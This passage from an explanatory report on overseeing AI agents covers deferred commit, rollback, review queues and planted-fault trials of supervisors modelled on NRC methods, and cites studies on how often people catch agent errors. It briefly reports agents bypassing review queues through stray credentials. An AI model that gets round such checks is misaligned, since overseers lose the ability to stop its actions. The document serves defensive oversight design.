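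Rollback may therefore make the agent more reliable, leaving fewer mistakes for a reviewer to find. But a model's confidence is a poor substitute for a reviewer when judging what the owner wants. The model could assign high confidence to a match between two charges without any information that the customer meant to buy two lamps.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses provisional copies to save time. While an agent waits for a slow test to finish, a smaller model predicts the agent's next steps, and the software runs them on private copies. It keeps a result only if the agent then requests exactly that step and nothing the step depended on has changed. The kept results take effect in the agent's original order, even if the steps finished in a different order.

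The system completed 100 programming tasks 1.31 times as fast on average, and an audit of 4,010 results found none that it had wrongly accepted. The system's checks are easier than a reviewer's, because the software only has to confirm that a result matches what the agent would have obtained anyway. If the agent's plan is wrong, the system carries it out faster. Some steps, including service restarts and final submissions, still have to run in the normal order.

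Staging can also help a user who changes the instructions partway through. *REVISE* (2026) holds an agent's effects until it has checked which parts of the work still fit the revised instructions. If the manager decides halfway through that the payroll folder should stay where it is, the agent may need to redo only the steps that involved that folder.

Most of these systems are research prototypes, and the undo features in everyday products have a mixed record. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed public evidence on 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, and of the 15 reports about rollback, only one did. One user's "undo" command also erased the user's own changes, and another user's removed the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers.

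These figures show that a company should test its rollback before relying on it, but they do not give a failure rate, because people are far more likely to report an undo that fails than one that works. Hapuarachchi also found no everyday agent product that compensates for effects in outside systems, and almost no evidence that anyone uses the research prototypes in real work.

### Where deferred commit does not work

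Some effects cannot wait because the agent needs the answer. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, distinguish three cases:

- The software can apply a file change to a copy, and the agent can keep working with the copy.
- If a request only returns a confirmation, such as a request to send an email, the software can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply.
- If the agent needs the actual content of the reply, such as the price of a flight, someone has to allow or refuse the request before the agent can continue.

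Stand-in replies also carry a risk. If an agent books a hotel room, receives a stand-in confirmation and plans a week of meetings around it, the whole plan may fail if the hotel is full when the real request is sent. Atomix avoids this by making the reservation immediately, but cancelling it may cost a fee.

In live trading and conversation, almost every step depends on a real reply to the one before. A trading agent cannot hold an order for an hour while someone reviews it and still expect the old price. A customer service agent can hold its first message for review, but it cannot write the second until the customer has answered. For such jobs, limits on spending or on what the agent may promise are more useful than holding its actions for review.

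Many outside services have no draft or test mode, so the user's own software must hold requests in a queue until someone reviews them. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the service, such as the stray token at PocketOS. Salas tested eight cases in which an agent bypassed the queue. A comparison with the service's records revealed all eight, but only after the effects had occurred.

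Releasing several effects can also fail partway, which is a problem when some of them can't be undone. If a company announces a price change by email and on its website, the email may go out and the website update may then fail. Without two-phase commit, a protocol that applies either all the changes or none, the software can only keep retrying and tell someone which part succeeded. The company can reduce the damage by updating the website first, because that is easy to reverse.

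Rollback can cause an action to happen twice. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that returns to an earlier state may write a slightly different version of a request it has already sent, and the server may treat the second version as a new request. An agent could pay an invoice, lose its record of the payment in a rollback and pay again. Rollback must therefore not erase the record of released effects.

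Finally, a result may be too large to review. Programmers already use a form of deferred commit called a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that in June 2026 agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents about the problems this causes, and 35 described reviewers as unable to keep up.

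Treude and Baltes also cite figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. As organizations adopted more AI, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the number merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Some of those changes may have been reviewed elsewhere, such as in a conversation with an agent. But holding changes for review gives people only nominal control if they then merge them without looking.

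AI reviewers can take on some of the work, but they too have trouble with large changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers were less likely to find a bug in a larger change, or in one that mixed several kinds of files.

An organization can divide a large task into parts and review each separately. If the parts are too small, though, the reviewer may miss problems that span several of them. In the outage example, someone who reviewed the log summary and the Slack message separately might never connect the message to the key. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that each transaction should contain the smallest set of effects that must succeed or fail together. For the refund agent, that would be one customer's refund, order note and email.

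### The refund job from task to release

Deferred commit would change how the refund agent handles its 14 apparent double charges. The shop owner gives the agent a copy of the order records and permission to read the payments database. As with the shop's invoices, only a gateway has the passwords, in this case those needed to send refunds and emails.

1. **The agent prepares the refunds.** It starts at noon, makes its 57 calls and finishes about four minutes later. Each time it requests a refund, the gateway adds the request to a queue and replies "queued". The order note needs a confirmation number from the payment company, which does not exist yet, so the agent leaves a blank for the gateway to fill in later.
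2. **The gateway runs automatic checks.** It confirms that there is one refund per customer, that no refund is larger than the duplicate charge, and that each email will go to the address on the order. All 14 pass.
3. **The owner reviews the result.** The owner returns from lunch at 1 p.m. and sees one row per customer, with the charges next to the orders. Twelve customers have two charges but only one order. The other two have two orders each, so they meant to buy the item twice. The owner rejects those two refunds, and the gateway discards the notes and emails that go with them. At 30 seconds a row, the review takes seven minutes.
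4. **The gateway checks the facts again.** Just before each payment, it asks the payment company whether the customer has already received the money. One customer complained to their bank at 12:40, and the bank has reversed the charge. The gateway cancels that refund and tells the owner.
5. **The gateway releases the rest.** For each of the remaining 11 customers, it sends the refund with a unique reference, waits for the real confirmation, completes the note and then sends the email. If a refund fails, the note and email stay in the queue.

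The shop makes no wrong refunds, and customers wait about an hour longer than if the agent had paid them directly. The review works mainly because the screen shows the orders next to the charges. If it had shown only names and amounts, all 14 rows would have looked equally reasonable, and the owner could have spent the whole afternoon on them without finding the two mistakes.

A small gap remains in step 4, because a bank could reverse a charge just after the gateway has checked it. The payment company could close this gap by refusing to refund a charge that a bank has already reversed.

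The owner also has little time to act after pressing "approve", because the gateway can pay all 11 customers in less than a minute. An owner who notices a mistake then is again trying to stop fast software. A ten-minute delay between approval and release would give the owner a chance to reconsider.

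## Testing whether the oversight works

A ten-minute delay before release protects the shop only if the owner would notice a mistake in that time, and only a trial can show that. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, faces a similar problem when it decides whether a power plant may rely on people to work equipment by hand after a fire, and it has a method for deciding.

### Feasible, then reliable

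In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged cables for both safety equipment and its backups. The NRC then required plants to separate the two with fire barriers or distance. Many plants instead planned to send someone to open a valve or throw a switch. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide for the agency's reviewers, explains how a plant can show that this person would succeed.

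An action is feasible if someone can do it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. Zhu and Cai make a similar point about agents, that one completed task is evidence of capability but provides little information about rare failures.

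The method has four steps:

1. Engineers calculate the time from the first indication of trouble until the damage, allowing for a fire that spreads quickly.
2. A crew carries out the whole response, from noticing the fire to confirming that the action worked, while someone times it.
3. The engineers compare the two times. If the crew was fast enough, the action is feasible.
4. They add time for whatever the drill left out. If the total still fits, the crew has enough time to act reliably.

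The plant picks the crew at random, not just from those who trained most recently. Tools stay where they are normally kept, and valve wheels that are usually stiff are left that way. If an operator would normally be at the far end of the plant, the time spent walking from there is included. Nobody who would be fighting the fire can take part.

Even a strict drill leaves out conditions such as smoke and water on the floor, and an operator may have to mime turning a valve because the reactor is running. Crews also differ in strength, memory, teamwork and how they react to pressure or a breathing mask.

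An earlier draft, NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2004), proposed a fixed margin, requiring the time available to be at least twice the time the crew took. If a drill took 12 minutes, at least 24 minutes would have to be available. An expert panel had agreed on this factor as a minimum. The NRC then abandoned the rule that the draft supported, and the 2007 guide describes the factor of two only as an illustration.

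Unlike the 30-minute rule, this method tests the people who would do the job. If a crew fails the demonstration, the plant has to change the action or protect the equipment in another way. But the guide warns that the method may not work at all for complicated actions when the time available is "tens of minutes, at most", and an agent's supervisor may have only seconds.

### Planting faults in an agent's work

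Suppose a company has five supervisors, each watching a separate copy of an AI agent that pays one supplier invoice every two minutes. Software shows the supervisor each payment and holds it for two minutes. Stopping the agent during that time cancels the payment. The company relies on the supervisors to catch wrong payments before the hold ends.

To test the supervisors, the company plants wrong invoices among the real ones. It copies past mistakes, such as a duplicate invoice with a new number or a supplier's changed bank account. Each planted payment would go to an account the company owns, so a missed one costs nothing. The supervisors know that the company runs these tests, but not when.

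The faults a company plants can determine the result of its test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed the hidden defect in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% of attempts at another. A company that planted only obvious mistakes would learn very little about its supervisors.

The faults also have to be rare, because people catch more of them when they expect them, but this makes the test slow. At one fault per 80 hours of supervision, a single supervisor would need 40 working weeks to encounter 20 faults. Five supervisors would need eight weeks and would encounter four faults each.

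For each fault, the company records four things separately:

- **Noticing:** when the supervisor first opens or questions the invoice, according to a screen recording.
- **Understanding:** whether and when the supervisor worked out what was wrong. The recording gives a rough time, and the company asks for an explanation immediately afterward, since a stop for the wrong reason was luck.
- **Stop command:** when the supervisor pressed the button.
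- **Halt:** when the payments actually ceased, according to the bank rather than the supervisor's screen.

An alarm helps a supervisor who notices a problem too late, but not one who looks at the right invoice and misjudges it, so the two failures need different remedies. *Looks Fine to Me* includes 35 cases in which a participant's own check exposed the defect. Participants recognized it in 30 of them and fixed it in 26.

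The company must count false stops too. A supervisor who stopped every payment would catch every fault, but the agent would be useless.

Under the NRC's guide, nuclear plants assume that trouble starts at the moment that leaves operators the least time to respond. The company should likewise introduce some test faults during the busiest hour or just before a shift ends.

The hardest condition to reproduce is a long period in which nothing goes wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence of how such a period affects people. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also fixed more defects in the second round (51%, up from 28% in the first), just after they had seen their first-round results.

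A supervisor who has just failed a test is probably more alert than usual, so the company should wait through several trouble-free weeks before testing again. It should report the first fault after that period separately.

It also has to repeat the test when the agent changes. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories between runs may behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. They suggest defining when evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A new model, a new screen or a second agent per supervisor is a good reason to treat the old results as expired.

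### What experiments have found so far

Research gives only a rough idea of what such a trial would find. Four studies from 2026 looked closely at people overseeing coding, web or other agents, but none timed people trying to stop a running agent before a deadline. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands comes closer, but it tested people approving an agent's actions rather than watching it run.

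*Looks Fine to Me* reports the clearest detection rate. Its 36 programmers each did six short tasks with a coding agent, and two of the six tasks had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required one, so lack of effort alone does not explain the misses. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

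Participants' confidence was almost no indication of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure either, so a company can't use a questionnaire or an eye tracker instead of planting faults. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents made no clear difference.

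These programmers were checking finished code and had no two-minute limit. Someone watching a live run would probably be worse at catching defects this subtle, though perhaps better at catching something as obvious as a deleted database.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve employees of a large technology company supervised a live web agent on three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza or comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. They could edit the agent's plan, interrupt it or take over the browser. Even so, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In one, the participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to an order, but the basket held only two. The figure depends on both how often the agent erred and how often people missed the error, so it is not a detection rate.

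The same researchers later tested a new display. People using it were 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the old one, but only 0.18 more accurate. When they missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display. The study had 12 participants, so all three figures are rough, but the last is a reason not to judge a display by how confident its users feel. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

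To stop an agent in time, a person has to be watching it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do during the minute or two that an agent needs for one step of a job. Ten of the 12 daily users they interviewed often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was searching the wrong folder. But watching often felt like wasted time, and the agent's log was hard to follow. One user regularly failed to notice that a run had finished, even while watching for it.

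Pu and colleagues observed 16 people making videos or small web tools with an agent. The median wait for the agent was 76 seconds. People left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. They were therefore watching the agent for at most 65% of the waiting time. People probably watch less in ordinary work, since these participants knew that researchers were recording them.

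A side panel that listed the agent's decisions and suggested ideas cut the time participants spent in other tabs from 35% to 13%. Six people used it to discover an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. Raising the share of time that someone is looking from 65% to 87% would improve the chance of preventing a harm by a third if nothing else changed, but many participants watched the panel instead of the agent's code. Participants also rated the work as more mentally demanding with the panel, at 5 out of 7 instead of 2.5. Pu and colleagues planted no errors, so their results don't show whether the panel helped people catch more of them.

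A person supervising several agents also has to notice when one needs attention. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers ran several coding agents at once, with and without a set of tools that included a planner and a dashboard. The dashboard showed when an agent had finished, hit an error, asked a question or got stuck. With these tools, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and were more aware of when an agent needed them.

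The 16 developers did not feel much more in control with the new tools. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own control at 4.31, up from 3.94, and their success in redirecting agents at 4.13, up from 3.94. Neither change was statistically significant. An agent that is actively doing the wrong thing triggers none of the dashboard's four signals. One developer reported "a tendency to just keep going forward" and inspecting the work less deeply. Fourteen developers preferred the new tools, but this isn't evidence that the tools improve safety, because Long and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught more mistakes.

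### Twenty faults, nine stopped in time

After eight weeks, the company with five supervisors has these results:

| What happened | Faults |
|---|---|
| Noticed and stopped before the payment left | 9 |
| Noticed and stopped too late | 3 |
| Noticed but judged to be fine | 2 |
| Not noticed | 6 |

The supervisors noticed 14 of the 20 faults (70%) but prevented only nine (45%). With so few trials, the true prevention rate could be quite different. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is 23% to 68%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the calculation assumes the trials are independent, whereas four trials with the same person are likely to resemble each other.

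Suppose the company wanted its supervisors to succeed on nine faults in ten, the rate that British guidance assumes for an operator answering an ordinary alarm. Even the top of the range is far below 90%, and if that were the true rate, a result this bad would occur less than once in a million such tests. The design therefore cannot rely on the supervisors. They prevent some losses and are worth keeping, but the company needs another safeguard, such as software that blocks any payment to a changed bank account until someone has phoned the supplier.

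A longer hold would not be enough. At most, it could have made the three late stops happen in time, which would raise the rate to 60%. The other eight faults went through because nobody noticed them or the supervisor misjudged them.

The company would reach a very different conclusion from the average response. These are the times, in seconds, from the wrong payment's appearance until the halt in the 12 cases where someone pressed stop:

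31, 38, 44, 52, 58, 66, 75, 88, 104, 131, 170, 260

A quarter of the stops came after the two-minute hold had ended, even though the average response took 93 seconds. That average also leaves out the eight faults that nobody stopped. Stopping one wrong payment quickly does not recover another that went out 50 seconds before the stop. As with drivers taking over from automated cars, the amount of harm depends on the slow responses.

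The NRC's draft factor of two would require a response within 60 seconds, and only five of the 20 responses were that fast. The company may not need the full factor, since unannounced trials with five people already include some of the variation that the factor is meant to cover. But they don't include all of it. For example, no supervisor had to deal with a wrong payment during a fire alarm or a network failure.

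The company should write down what counts as a pass before the first trial, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. Its criteria might be:

| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence that supervisors stop at least 90% of faults in time | 9 of 20 | No |
| Payments cease within 5 seconds of the stop command | 12 of 12 | Yes |
| At most one false stop per 100 hours | 8 in 1,600 hours | Yes |
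| Similar success after six trouble-free weeks | Not yet tested | Not yet |

The first criterion is harder to meet than it looks. If the supervisors stopped 20 faults out of 20, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that they stop at least 86% of faults. To show a rate of 90% with the same confidence, they would have to stop 29 out of 29, or at least 45 out of 46. To show 99%, they would have to stop 299 out of 299, which would take this company more than two years at its present pace. The company therefore can't establish by trial that people catch a harm 99 times in 100. If a harm is serious enough to require that rate, the company has to rely on something else.

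### Signs that a control has become nominal

Between trials, the company can look for warning signs in its ordinary records:

- **Approvals come faster than anyone can read.** A request of 60 words takes about 15 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in three has not read it.
- **Long and short requests take the same time.** The reviewer is probably responding to the box on the screen and not to what is in it.
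- **Nobody has rejected anything in months.** Suppose a reviewer gets five requests a day and one in 100 deserves refusal. The chance that 300 in a row, about three months' worth, are all fine is only 5%.
- **Every recorded stop came after the harm.** The supervisors are cleaning up rather than preventing anything.
- **The agent's window is usually hidden behind other work.** The supervisor may still be responsible for the agent, but is not watching it.
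- **Alerts go unanswered,** like the 97 emails at Knight Capital.
- **Nobody has pressed the stop since the software last changed.** It may no longer reach everything the agent has started.
- **The number of agents has grown but the number of supervisors has not.** Either each action now gets less attention or some get none.

None of these proves that the control has failed. A reviewer with an excellent agent may have nothing to reject for months, and the records would look the same if the reviewer had stopped reading. The company can check which is happening by planting a few requests that should be rejected. If the reviewer approves even one that is plainly wrong, the company should stop relying on the reviewer's approvals until it has run the full trial again.
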